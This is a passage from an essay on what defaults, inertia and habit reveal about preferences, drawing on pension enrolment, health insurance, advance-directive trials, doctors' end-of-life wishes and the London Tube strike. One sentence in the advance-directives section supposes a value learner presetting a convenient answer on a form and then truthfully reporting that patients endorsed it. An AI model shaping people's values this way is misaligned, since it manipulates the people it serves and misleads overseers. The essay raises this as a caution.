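Few employers have made everybody choose, so researchers usually have two defaults to compare but no neutral baseline. Goldin and Reck worked out how much researchers can learn from this comparison. Besides consistent choosers, who would decide the same way under either default, a workforce may include default-followers, who would do whatever was preset, and defiers, who would enrol only if the company had not already enrolled them. Researchers see each person under just one default, so they cannot sort everyone into these groups, but they can estimate the size of each group.

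The method rests on four assumptions:

- The default does not change what people want.
- Employees hired under the two defaults would, on average, have made the same choices in the same circumstances.
- Consistent choosers want what they choose.
- There are no defiers.

Given these assumptions, anyone who enrolled under opt-in must be a consistent chooser who wants to be in the plan, because a default-follower would have stayed out. At the insurance company this was 49.1% of employees. Anyone who declined under automatic enrolment must be a consistent chooser who wants to be out, and this was 14.1%. Since the two sets of employees are alike, both percentages apply to the whole workforce. Consistent choosers therefore make up 63.2% of it, and the share of them who prefer enrolment is

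49.1 / (49.1 + 14.1) = 77.7%

The other 36.8% are default-followers, and so far nothing is known about what they prefer.

The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both defaults. Someone who always gives in to the wish to spend now would decline either way, and the method would count her as preferring not to save. Goldin and Reck found some evidence that employees at this company had better reasons for declining. The groups in which consistent choosers were least keen on enrolment were also the most likely to leave within two years, before they could keep the employer's contribution. Many were young and low-paid. They may have declined because they expected to leave soon, rather than because they cared little about their old age.

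If there are defiers, the method misclassifies them. A defier hired under opt-in enrols and appears to want the plan, while one hired under automatic enrolment declines and appears not to. Equal numbers are counted as wanting and not wanting the plan, which moves the estimate towards 50%, so the 77.7% becomes a minimum. Participation rose under automatic enrolment in every group that Goldin and Reck could distinguish by pay, age, sex and race, as one would expect if there were no defiers, although each group could still include a few. Defiers are easier to imagine on the Dutch donor register, where some people refused partly because they felt the new law had been imposed on them.

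### From consistent choosers to everyone else

The share of all employees who want to be in the plan depends on what the default-followers want. It is 49% if none of them want to be in it and 86% if all of them do. Narrowing this range requires a further assumption, and Goldin and Reck show how much the estimate depends on which one the researcher picks.

| Assumption | Default-followers who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
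|---|---|---|
| Defiers may exist | unknown | 35% to 100% |
| No defiers | unknown | 49% to 86% |
| No defiers, and default-followers are like consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| No defiers, and default-followers are like consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| No defiers, and people follow the default when they have little to gain by leaving it | 56% | 69% |

At this company, default-followers do not appear to want the same things as consistent choosers. The share of consistent choosers was about 40 percentage points higher among employees earning over $50,000 than among those earning under $20,000, and consistent choosers in the higher-paid group were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. Default-followers were thus concentrated among the people least keen on the plan. Comparing employees of the same pay, age, sex and race removes part of the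 problem, but they can still differ in ways that affect both their wish to save and their tendency to keep the default.

The difference between pay groups also makes it risky to use a single figure for the pull of the default. Low-paid employees may have followed the default more often because it pulled harder on them or because their preferences were weaker. If it pulled harder, an analyst who subtracted the same average pull from everyone's record would overestimate low-paid employees' desire to save when enrolment was automatic and underestimate it when they had to opt in.

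Researchers can learn directly what some default-followers want by making the decision easier for a random part of the workforce, for instance with a simpler form. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with an imaginary internet company. In its ordinary system, 40% of customers share their data under opt-in and 65% under opt-out, so 75% are consistent choosers. Suppose that in a simplified system the figures are 45% and 50%, so 95% are consistent choosers. The simplification has then changed 20% of customers from default-followers into consistent choosers. Sharing under opt-in has risen by 5 points, so a quarter of these customers want to share their data and the rest do not. The wishes of the 5% who still follow the default remain unknown.

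### The method applied to organ donation

The online experiment on organ donation allows a check that pension data seldom do, because it tested both defaults and included a group with no default. Under opt-in, 42% of participants agreed to donate, while under opt-out, 82% agreed and 18% refused. If there were no defiers, 60% of participants (42% + 18%) were consistent choosers, and 70% of those (42/60) favoured donation. The remaining 40% were default-followers, so the share of all participants who favoured donation lies between 42% and 82%.

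Among participants who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. If their answers reflect what people prefer, and x is the share of default-followers who agree when someone asks them,

0.42 + 0.40x = 0.79

which makes x about 92%. A researcher with only the two defaults, who assumed that default-followers were like consistent choosers, would have put support for donation at 70% instead of 79%.

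The noisy-choice model does worse if it assumes that the default pulls equally hard in both directions. The log-odds of agreeing are −0.32 under opt-in and 1.52 under opt-out. With an equal pull, the preference lies halfway between them, at 0.60, or 64%. Measured from the 79% baseline, the pull was very uneven, at about 1.6 towards not donating and 0.2 towards donating. This could not be detected from the two default results alone, because the equal-pull model has two unknowns and fits any two percentages perfectly. A good fit is therefore no evidence that its assumption is right.

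A correction for inertia has to come from evidence about the decision in question, so the researcher could not have taken one from the pension data either. At the insurance company, people who followed the default seemed less keen on enrolment than consistent choosers were, whereas in the donation experiment they seemed keener on donating. People may leave a pension form alone because they do not expect to gain much from the plan, and leave a donor form alone because they would rather not think about death, whatever they feel about helping a stranger.

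These estimates come from only 161 people. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 54 members, and the 95% margin of error around the 92% is roughly 36 percentage points. That range includes 70%, so default-followers may have been no different from consistent choosers. The gap between the observed 79% and the predicted 64% also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If we also allow for defiers, the two defaults alone would rule out only a share below 24%. The example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of what people think about organ donation.

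### How much of the effect lasts

Early pension studies usually measured the effect of a default over a fairly short period, among employees who were still with the company. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimated how much of the effect remains over the longer run. They studied nine companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

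Projecting the first year's results forward, as one might from the early studies, made the policies appear to raise saving by 2.6% of income. The full estimate, which allows for later choices, job changes and withdrawals, was 0.6%. Automatic enrolment on its own added 0.6%, and automatic increases added 0.2% where employees already had automatic enrolment.

Part of the decline comes from employees under opt-in catching up, as they did at the financial services firm. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate by Choukhmane, from 46 plans, that after the first year automatic enrolment no longer adds to the total contributions of people who stay with their employer. They also infer that at one of the nine companies, which enrolled people at 5% of salary, some employees would have saved more without the default. The gap in total contributions between the two groups there fell from 2.3% of income to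 0.6% by the end of the first year, although more people were still participating under automatic enrolment.

Fewer employees accepted automatic increases in their pension contributions than earlier research had suggested. A previous study had put acceptance at about 85%, but for most of its plans the data showed only whether people had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions actually rose, and found that across 21 companies, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Around 60% accepted in a much larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, where each increase may have been less noticeable.

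Employees also took out 42% of their balances in cash when they left a company. Another default was partly responsible for this, so the withdrawals do not necessarily show that employees had never wanted to save. During the study period, an employer could close any account holding less than $1,000 and send the employee a cheque without asking. Nearly all the money in such accounts left the pension system, compared with about half in accounts just above the threshold. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so more of the savings it produced left the system in this way.

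The nine companies are a small sample, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The results still make the early participation figures seem a less reliable measure of what people want, because some employees under opt-in were going to join anyway and some of those under automatic enrolment did not keep the money.

### Persistence and stable taste

Inertia is harder to recognise when people keep making the same choice for years, because a stable preference produces the same record. Economists, following James Heckman, distinguish state dependence, in which having chosen something makes a person more likely to choose it again, from heterogeneity, in which people differ in what they like.

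Suppose that a company's employees choose between insurance plans A and B every year, and that 82% pick the same plan as the year before. Either preference or inertia alone could produce this figure. If each year half the employees choose A with a probability of 90% and the other half choose B with the same probability, the chance that someone repeats their choice is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If instead nobody has a preference, but 64% of employees keep their plan without looking at their options in a given year and the other 36% toss a coin, the share who repeat their choice is 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82.

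A third year of data can distinguish between these two explanations. If tastes explain the pattern, 89% of employees who have picked A twice will pick it again, because choosing A twice suggests that someone likes it. If inertia explains it, the figure stays at 82%. In real workforces, however, tastes drift, and people may become less likely to switch the longer they stay with a plan, so an analyst who relies on long histories has to make assumptions about both.

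A better approach is to study people who have no previous choice to repeat. Handel's *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013) uses a major change in the health insurance that a large firm offered its staff. His LSE article *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) describes two groups of about 1,500 employees each, with almost identical demographics. One group joined in the year premiums rose and chose a plan from scratch. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of them had comprehensive insurance as their default. The new employees were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance at the higher price.

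The two groups faced the same premiums, so differences in taste are an unlikely explanation unless a single year with a plan changed what people wanted from it. Handel also estimated employees' health risks and their attitudes to risk, since someone who expects large medical bills has good reason to keep an expensive plan. After allowing for both, he calculated that employees lost an average of $2,032 a year by not switching to the plan that suited them best. An analyst who treated every decision to stay as a preference would have to conclude that employees valued their existing plan at least that much more than the alternative.

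Correcting people's choices does not necessarily leave them better off as a group. If inertia falls, healthy employees move to cheaper plans and those who expect high medical bills stay in the comprehensive one, whose premiums then rise. This sorting by risk is called adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (2011), the working-paper version of his study, Handel estimated that a policy to reduce inertia would have helped if premiums had stayed fixed, but would double the existing welfare loss from adverse selection once they adjusted.

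### Why the cause of inertia matters for welfare

Pension researchers face a related problem even when they agree on how strongly defaults affect choices. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) compared several explanations for why employees keep a preset contribution rate, including the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring, where the preset rate influences the rate people choose. They found that the best default and the size of its benefit depend on which explanation one accepts and which of a person's choices one treats as a guide to their welfare.

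If opting out is a real burden, a good default spares as many people as possible the trouble. If people are merely procrastinating, a company may serve them better by making them decide, or even by setting a default so unattractive that they act. Anchoring is a deeper problem, because the choices of an employee who would have been content with either 3% or 6%, depending on the company's default, provide no independent standard for judging either rate. Bernheim and colleagues still found fairly robust arguments for two very different defaults, zero and the highest contribution that the employer will match.

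In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring employees to choose works best when they differ widely in how much they should save and are prone to procrastinate, while a default works better when they know too little to choose well. The model assumes that a person's patient, long-term preferences are the ones that count. That assumption is a value judgement and could not have been inferred from enrolment records.

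Goldin and Reck estimate how a company's best policy depends on how much of the apparent cost of opting out is real. Employees in their pension data behaved as if opting out cost them about $2,000. If less than roughly $120 to $180 of this is real, the company should encourage everyone to choose, and if more is real, it should pick the default that the fewest people will want to leave. In Choukhmane's model, which Choi and colleagues describe, a cost of only $250 can explain why people keep the default, because new employees who may soon change jobs gain little from enrolling at once. The two models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the real cost in Choukhmane's model would be above Goldin and Reck's threshold if the whole $250 were a genuine burden, and below it if most of the $250 reflected procrastination.

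## Advance directives and whether people endorse the default they were given

Pension records show who keeps a default, but employers seldom tell employees that a default may have influenced them and then let them choose again. Medical researchers have done this with seriously ill patients, using advance directives, which are legal documents in which people state what care they want if they later cannot speak for themselves. The researchers had already marked an answer on some of the forms.

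### Two trials of preset forms

Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, recruited 132 outpatients aged 50 or over with incurable diseases of the chest, mostly lung cancer and chronic lung disease. The advance directive form asked patients whether their care should aim mainly to relieve pain and suffering or to extend life, and whether they wanted each of five treatments that might keep them alive, such as a feeding tube. The study randomly assigned patients to one of three versions of the form. One had comfort already marked and the treatments refused, another had life extension marked and the treatments accepted, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could change a preset answer by crossing it out and initialling another.

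A larger trial led by Halpern, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), repeated the experiment at 20 clinics, with patients of whom about three quarters had cancer. These are the results for the 94 patients in the first trial and the 264 in the second who returned valid forms:

| Form | Comfort, 2013 | Other, 2013 | Comfort, 2020 | Other, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
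| Comfort preset | 77% | 23% | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| Nothing preset | 61% | 39% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Life extension preset | 43% | 57% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

"Other" covers people who chose life extension or stated no overall goal. The preset answers also affected decisions about particular treatments. In the first trial, 42% of patients refused resuscitation on the form that preset refusal, 32% on the blank form and 20% on the form that preset acceptance.

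In the first trial, 28% of patients never returned a form, and in the second, 46% didn't. Counting them all as not having chosen comfort shrinks the gap between the two preset forms from 34 percentage points to 19 in the first trial, and from 26 to 12 in the second. Halpern and colleagues consider this method heavily biased towards finding no effect, since failing to return a form is not a decision against comfort.

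After patients in the first trial returned their forms, a researcher telephoned them and explained what a default was and how the other forms differed. The researcher then read their answers back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 wanted to reconsider. One changed only the person he had named to make decisions for him, and the other did not return a new form before the study ended, so nobody changed their goal of care. Two months later, patients in all three groups were equally satisfied with their planning, with average scores above 4.5 out of 5.

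The second trial also followed patients for a median of 18 months. They spent a median of 554 days alive and out of hospital with comfort preset, 486 with nothing preset and 550 with life extension preset, but these differences were not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ in quality of life, admissions to intensive care, place of death or hospital costs. Halpern said in *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020) that his team had expected the comfort default to improve some of these outcomes.

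This result is weak evidence about whether patients meant what they had chosen. So many forms never came back that the share of patients with a comfort directive differed by only 12 percentage points between the two preset groups, too little to change average outcomes much. A directive also matters only once a patient can no longer decide, and doctors do not always follow it. Dreicer, summarising a study from Washington state, reports that 38% of patients with medical orders limiting their treatment received aggressive end-of-life care that went against those orders.

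### How many patients the form swayed

Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients lack deep-seated preferences about how they are treated at the end of life. Goldin and Reck's method for pension plans gives a rough estimate of how many. Assuming nobody would reject whichever option was preset, the 43% who chose comfort when the form preset life extension and the 23% who turned comfort down when it was preset would have made the same choice on either form. The other 34% went along with whichever form they received. In the second trial, 26% did.

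By this estimate, between two thirds and three quarters of patients had a preference that the form did not change. Crossing out an answer about one's own death and initialling another is good evidence of what a person values. The claim about missing preferences therefore applies to at most the remaining quarter to third of patients.

The blank form suggests what this remaining group would choose unprompted. If x is the share of them who choose comfort when nothing is preset, the first trial gives

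0.43 + 0.34x = 0.61

so x is about 53%. The second trial gives 46%. In the online experiment on organ donation, by contrast, about 92% of default-followers agreed to donate when they had to choose. The near-even split among patients fits the idea that they had no preference, but it would also arise if half of them firmly wanted comfort and half firmly wanted a longer life. The estimates are also very imprecise, with a margin of error of nearly 50 points around the 46%. The blank form in the first trial listed comfort first, which may have made that answer more popular.

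### Why standing by an answer does not reveal an earlier value

Because patients received their forms at random, the groups should have held much the same mix of views beforehand. About a third of the patients in the first trial would therefore have chosen comfort and stood by it if given one form, but chosen something else and stood by that if given the other. At most one of these choices can match what such a patient valued before seeing the form, and neither does if the patient had no view.

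Patients in both preset groups seem to have met the standard for an endorsed value, at least in a telephone call. A default can therefore help produce a value that a person then endorses. A doctor who wants to respect a patient's present wishes may not mind where they came from, but their origin matters a great deal when a value learner designs the form, because it could preset whichever answer was convenient and then truthfully report that patients endorsed it.

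Disclosure is still a useful test when people change their answers. If many patients had done so after the call, that would have been good evidence that the form had overridden something they already cared about. In the Dutch donor survey, the share of default registrants content with their entry did fall slightly after an explanation. When nobody changes their answer, however, the result could mean several things.

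### Three explanations for the unchanged answers

Halpern and colleagues favour the view that patients construct a preference when asked for one. People rarely make decisions about the end of life and have almost no chance to learn whether an earlier choice served them well, so they may have no existing preference to report. On this view, they form one from the information available, including the option already marked on the form, and it then becomes their real preference.

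A Chinese study suggests limits to this view. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, gave similar forms to 179 hospital patients with advanced cancer. With comfort preset, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% when the form listed comfort first but left it unmarked. Ye and colleagues also conclude that patients had no deep-seated preferences. Yet even with comfort preset, these patients chose it less often than the American patients whose forms preset life extension. The comparison is rough because the Chinese patients were in hospital receiving active treatment, but patients' families, culture or medical situation evidently influence their answers too. The Chinese patients also knew that their answers would not affect their treatment, which gave them less reason to correct a preset answer.

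Patients may instead have been close to indifferent. Someone who sees comfort and a longer life as about equally good has little to gain by crossing out either, and no reason to change her answer when a researcher calls. In the noisy-choice model, her D is near zero, so even a small k determines her choice. She might say she was satisfied with whichever form she received, as patients in all the groups did. Unlike someone who constructs a preference while filling in the form, she still has none afterwards.

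The third possibility is that some patients had a contrary value all along and the telephone call did not reveal it. By the time of the call, their completed directive had become a new default. Changing it meant filling in another form and, under Pennsylvania law, finding two witnesses or a notary. Patients may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher that a mark on a form had swayed them. Finally, the only relevant patients were those who had followed the preset answer because it was preset, roughly 21 of the 61 with preset forms. If none of the 21 changed their goal, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 13%.

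One randomised trial suggests that a longer call, with more time to think, would not by itself have changed their answers. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill hospital patients whom researchers encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices about life support as patients who had to answer intuitively. But the trial compared groups, so deliberation could have changed individual patients' choices in opposite directions, and it did not test whether deliberation undoes the effect of a default.

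Answers given under a default held up less well in a more demanding test. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) asked 1,706 people to play the part of a patient or the patient's spouse. Patients completed a directive with or without comfort care as the default. Everyone then imagined that the patient would die without life-sustaining treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. Participants were more likely to override a choice of comfort care if it had been the default (odds ratio 1.5), and they had less confidence in directives with a default. They were no more likely to override choices that went against the default than the same choices on a form without one. These results fit indifference or a hidden contrary value better than a firm new preference, although the participants were imagining an illness and the scenario gave them a reason only to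 extend life.

A trial could distinguish the explanations better by interviewing patients about their values before they see any form, giving them a randomly chosen preset form, and some weeks later having them all complete a blank one. Requiring a fresh answer from everyone would make changing as easy as staying. The explanations predict different results:

| Evidence | Constructed preference | Near indifference | Contrary earlier value |
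|---|---|---|---|
| Interview before the form | No clear view | Either option would do | A clear view, against the preset answer |
| Blank form some weeks later | Same answer as on the preset form | Similar split whichever form came first | Return to the view in the interview |
| A modest reason to choose the other option | Most keep their answer | Many switch | They switch if it supports their earlier view |

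The interview might itself lead patients to form a preference, so some of them should skip it. Patients may also repeat an old answer to appear consistent, which would look like a constructed preference. Offering the modest reason helps distinguish the two, since patients who only want to appear consistent should change their answer more easily than those who have come to care.

### Resuscitation as the standing order

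Most patients who reach a crisis in hospital face a default even outside research studies. If a patient's heart stops, staff normally attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) unless a doctor has entered an order not to. Alex Smith notes on a blog for palliative care doctors that full resuscitation is arguably the default for a patient without a form. A recorded attempt may therefore mean that the patient wanted CPR, that the doctor thought it worthwhile, or that nobody had raised the subject.

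The default of giving CPR matches what many patients say they want. In *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Preferences of People Receiving Dialysis*, 738 of 876 patients (84%) definitely or probably wanted CPR. But when asked about their future care, only 23% of those 738 said they valued prolonging life, while 43% valued comfort and the rest were unsure. An analyst who assumed that patients who want CPR rank length of life above comfort would be wrong about many of them.

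The care patients receive is no better a guide to what they value. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation*, another study of dialysis patients, found that most of those who died during follow-up had received relatively intensive care, whether they had said they valued comfort or prolonging life.

### What doctors want for themselves

Doctors know what resuscitation involves, so researchers have compared what they would want with what their patients get. In *Do Unto Others*, Periyakoil, Neri and colleagues (2014) had 1,081 doctors at two Californian hospitals complete a simulated advance directive, and 88.3% chose the option that corresponds to no resuscitation if terminally ill. They ask why doctors keep giving dying patients intensive treatment that they would refuse themselves. Periyakoil's explanation in Medical Xpress (2014) is that "our current default is 'doing'" and that hospitals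 train and reward doctors for it.

The wording of the form makes the 88.3% less striking. The option most doctors chose applied, among other cases, if "the likely risks and burdens of treatment would outweigh the expected benefits", and few people would want treatment in those circumstances. The alternative was to prolong life as long as possible within accepted medical standards. Nearly all the doctors were under 40 and just finishing their training, and the study did not record how they treated their own patients.

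Newer surveys asked about a specific case. Mroz, Dierickx and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ preferences for their own end of life*, surveyed 1,157 doctors in Europe, North America and Australia. The doctors imagined having advanced cancer, severe pain and at most two weeks to live. Only 0.5% considered CPR a good option. Mroz, Daenen and colleagues (2024), in *Associations between physicians’ personal preferences for end-of-life decisions*, report that 99.1% of the same doctors considered CPR a poor option both for themselves and for a patient in a similar condition.

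So in this scenario doctors apply the same standard to themselves and their patients. If such patients still receive CPR, the cause could be the standing order, a request from the patient or family, or fear of legal trouble. It is unlikely to be that their doctors value a few more days of life above comfort. The volunteers who answered may have had a special interest in the subject, but they would have to be very unusual to overturn a figure of 99%. A more serious limitation is that the case is extreme. Many patients who receive CPR have a better or uncertain prognosis, and doctors might reasonably favour it for them.

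*How do intensive care physicians wish to die?* (Gül, Uzman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 296 intensive care specialists in Istanbul. If terminally ill, 88.5% would refuse CPR. Some feared legal trouble and wrote that, without legal protection for do-not-resuscitate orders, they had to resuscitate patients who could not benefit. Like many employees, they were following a rule they disagreed with. But only 46% would make the same decisions for their spouse, children or parents as for themselves, and 47% were unsure. Gül and colleagues attribute this hesitation to a sense of family duty and fear of social disapproval. The doctors' own preferences are therefore an unreliable guide to what they think is right for someone else.

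Doctors' own deaths do not closely follow these stated wishes either. In *End-of-Life Care Received by Physicians Compared With Nonphysicians*, Wunsch, Scales and colleagues (2019) matched 2,507 doctors who had died in Ontario with 7,513 other people of similar age, sex, income and location. In their last six months, 20.8% of the doctors and 19.1% of the others entered intensive care, and the difference grew once the researchers allowed for the doctors' better health. The doctors also received more palliative care (52.9% against 47.4%). Rates of CPR were similar, at about 3%. Doctors may change their minds when they fall ill, or they may go along with hospital routine as other patients do. Many presumably also entered intensive care with some hope of recovery, a situation the surveys did not cover.

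### Algorithms that learn priorities from clinical records

Some researchers try to estimate medical priorities from clinical records, which contain thousands of decisions about patients whose condition is known in detail. Mihaela van der Schaar's group at the University of Cambridge has developed several methods for doing so. In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2021), Bica, Jarrett and colleagues assumed that a doctor considers what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment and weighs the predicted outcomes. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from intensive care records of antibiotic treatment.

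*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) allows the apparent weights to change as medical knowledge develops. It uses liver transplant records to trace how organ allocation evolved.

Neither model has a separate term for the effect of a default. An antibiotic order can continue until somebody stops it, so an algorithm that treats each further day as a new decision will count the doctor's inattention as a judgement that the benefits still outweigh the harms. Allocation rules rank patients waiting for a liver before a surgeon receives an offer, so the estimated weights may describe the allocation policy well, which was the aim of the study, without showing what any surgeon considers fair.

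Resuscitation orders show how large the error could be. Suppose half of all patients with two weeks to live still have the standing order for CPR. The log-odds of having the order are then 0, and a model without k implies that doctors are evenly divided over whether to resuscitate such patients. If only 1% of doctors favour it, as the surveys suggest, D is about −4.6 and k must be about 4.6. Some of this k would reflect requests from patients and families rather than inertia.

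An analyst could tell the algorithm which treatments were already in place when the doctor made each decision. The algorithm would then estimate a weight for "already ordered", which would serve the same purpose as k but would appear in the results as one more thing the doctor values. To interpret the weight correctly, the analyst would need data from hospitals with different standing orders, or from one that began requiring doctors to record a decision about CPR for every patient on admission. It would also help if records distinguished orders that a doctor entered after talking to the patient from those that the software filled in, much as the Dutch donor register separates "yes" from "no objection".

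## Commuting routes and the meaning of habit

Commuters choose their own routes to work, spend time on them every day and can try another the next day, so their journeys look like better evidence of what they prefer than a default entry on a donor register. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025) studied such choices using GPS records of Tokyo's morning rush hour. Commuters strongly favoured some routes and hardly ever took others, with few in between, and the features they seemed to look for stayed the same from season to season. The researchers concluded that commuters' decisions are consistent. But the records would look much the same if each commuter had settled on a route early and then stopped comparing alternatives.

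### The London Underground strike of 2014

A strike by London Underground staff on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) used the closures to find out whether commuters had been taking their best route.

In the working-paper version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tracked individual travel cards from 19 January to 15 February. They selected 18,113 cards whose owners had travelled between 7 and 10 a.m. on every weekday without a strike and on at least one of the strike days. They defined each person's usual journey by the stations where that person most often entered and left the network. They then compared commuters whom the strike had forced to change their usual journey with those who had been able to keep to it.

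The simplest result concerns 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every working morning before the strike. Those who departed from their usual journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to make a different journey on 14 February, the last working day in the data. In their magazine summary, *The upside of London Tube strikes*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) put the share who kept their new routes at around one in 20.

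That figure may be too high. Someone who started a new job in the week of the strike would count as both departing from her usual journey and switching. Grouping people by whether their usual first or last station had closed avoids this problem, because commuters did not choose which stations closed. This method gives 2.6 points, which is probably too low because it treats people whose connecting station closed as unaffected. The data also end just over a week after the strike, too soon to show how many people switched permanently.

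Even the lower figure is a problem for revealed preference. Both routes were open to these commuters in January and again on 7 February, but by February they had tried the new one. If the old route had been the best by their own standards, they would have gone back to it.

Inertia could also have kept people on the new route, because they had taken it most recently. Larcom and colleagues reply that habits take much longer than two days to form, and that many commuters kept trying different routes before settling on one. One person who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf started from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two stations afterwards and then kept to Elverson Road. Her choice after trying both is much better evidence of what she prefers than her earlier habit of starting from Sydenham.

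The commuters who had been forced to change their usual journey also cut their travel time by about 1% more than the others, or roughly 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip. If the whole saving went to the one in 20 who switched, each of them gained about six minutes. An analyst studying these people in January would have concluded that something about the slower route was worth at least six extra minutes of travel to them.

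### Why commuters had missed the better route

Part of the reason was the Underground map, which shows how the lines connect but distorts distances. Larcom and colleagues cite an estimate that the correlation between distances on the map and real distances is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are just 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the train between them. If poor information kept commuters on the wrong route, the strike should have changed more journeys where the map is more misleading. Seven of the researchers' twelve estimates showed this effect clearly. The map also doesn't show how fast the trains run, and there was some evidence that people on slow lines were more likely to switch.

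Commuters may have had good reason not to look for a better route. Trying an unfamiliar one takes attention and risks making a person late, so it is rational to stop searching once these drawbacks outweigh the expected gain from another trial. Larcom and colleagues assumed that the average saving of 40 seconds a day would last four years and, using research on commuting and life satisfaction, valued it at about £380. If a commuter was rational to stop searching, she would have had to demand more than this to try her most promising alternative for one day, after which she could have gone back to her old route.

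Forty seconds every weekday for four years adds up to about eleven and a half hours, so the calculation values an hour at roughly £33, which is high. Even at a third of that rate, a single trial would have to cost more than £120. A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes commuters knew how much time they could save. Someone who trusted the map may have expected to save none, and then even a small cost was reason enough not to look. The published version is suitably cautious, as Larcom and colleagues conclude only that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

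As with defaults, what we can infer about a commuter's values depends on why she kept her route. If she kept it because switching had a real downside, we can infer that she expected to gain no more than she would lose by switching, but if she never considered another route, we can't infer anything about how much she values her time.

### How psychologists recognise a habit

The strike mostly exposed a lack of information, which is different from habit. A commuter may think carefully about her route and still choose badly because her map is misleading. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, describe how a repeated action comes under the control of cues that have regularly accompanied it, such as a place, a preceding action or another person. People usually begin for a reason, but once the habit has formed, the cue can trigger the action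 after the reason has gone.

Researchers can therefore test for a habit by making the reward worthless and seeing whether the behaviour continues. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter later paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training then stopped pressing, while those with extensive training continued.

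*The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar experiment with cinema popcorn. The researchers gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box that was either an hour or seven days old, showed them 15 minutes of film trailers and weighed what was left. Participants disliked the stale popcorn whether or not they usually ate popcorn at the cinema. Those who rarely ate it there ate 30 percentage points less of a stale box than of a fresh one. Those with a strong habit ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale.

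Changing the situation made people's likes and dislikes matter again. Another 60 people watched music videos in a meeting room, where even those with a strong cinema habit ate 23 points less when the popcorn was stale. In a second experiment, 89 cinema-goers had to eat with either their usual hand or the other one. People with a strong habit ate at least as much stale popcorn as fresh when they used their usual hand, but 13 points less of it when they used the other.

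These results are less clear-cut than they sound. In the cinema, people with a strong habit ate about 10 points less stale popcorn than fresh. Chance could explain a gap of that size, but the margin of error also extends to the 23-point gap found in the meeting room. The 13-point difference between the two gaps falls just short of statistical significance. The overall pattern was significant in both experiments, though not by much (p = 0.043 and p = 0.029). Still, an analyst who had only the weighed boxes from the cinema might well have concluded that regular popcorn eaters don't mind it stale.

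### How much daily behaviour is habitual, and how much is intended

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing, whether they were doing it out of habit and whether they intended to. By their own reports, habit had triggered 65% of the behaviours and helped people carry out 88%, while 76% matched an intention. Habit can help someone carry out an action it didn't trigger, as when she deliberately decides to visit her sister and then drives there without thinking about the route.

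People often intend to do what they do out of habit. *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), a University of Surrey press release, reports that 46% of behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with people's intentions. According to the news site Silicon Canals, about 17% were habitual but unintended and 30% were intended but not habitual. People therefore intended a little over 70% of their habitual behaviours and a little over 80% of the rest, so knowing that an action is habitual is only weak evidence that the person didn't mean to do it. But an intended action doesn't necessarily reflect a value the person endorses. The London commuters presumably intended to take their old routes, and some dropped them as soon as they knew of a better one.

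Participants may also have been wrong about their own intentions. When Neal and colleagues asked 22 people in a pilot study why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said that it tastes good or gave a similar answer. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) suggest that people give such answers because a familiar setting brings an action to mind and they mistake this for their own choice. Mazar and Wood (2022) reported that people tend to explain their habits by moods or goals. Some of the 46% may therefore have been habits that people mistook for intentions.

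This makes asking people about their habits an imperfect check, but they can answer some questions more reliably than others. A cinema-goer may be wrong about why she eats popcorn and still know whether she wants to keep eating it when it is stale. Testing whether people endorse a habit only requires asking whether they want to continue it.

### Whether observers allow for habit

People who misread their own habits may also misread other people's. Psychologists have generally assumed that we infer what others want by treating them as rational planners, an everyday form of revealed preference. Gershman and colleagues tested whether people also account for habit.

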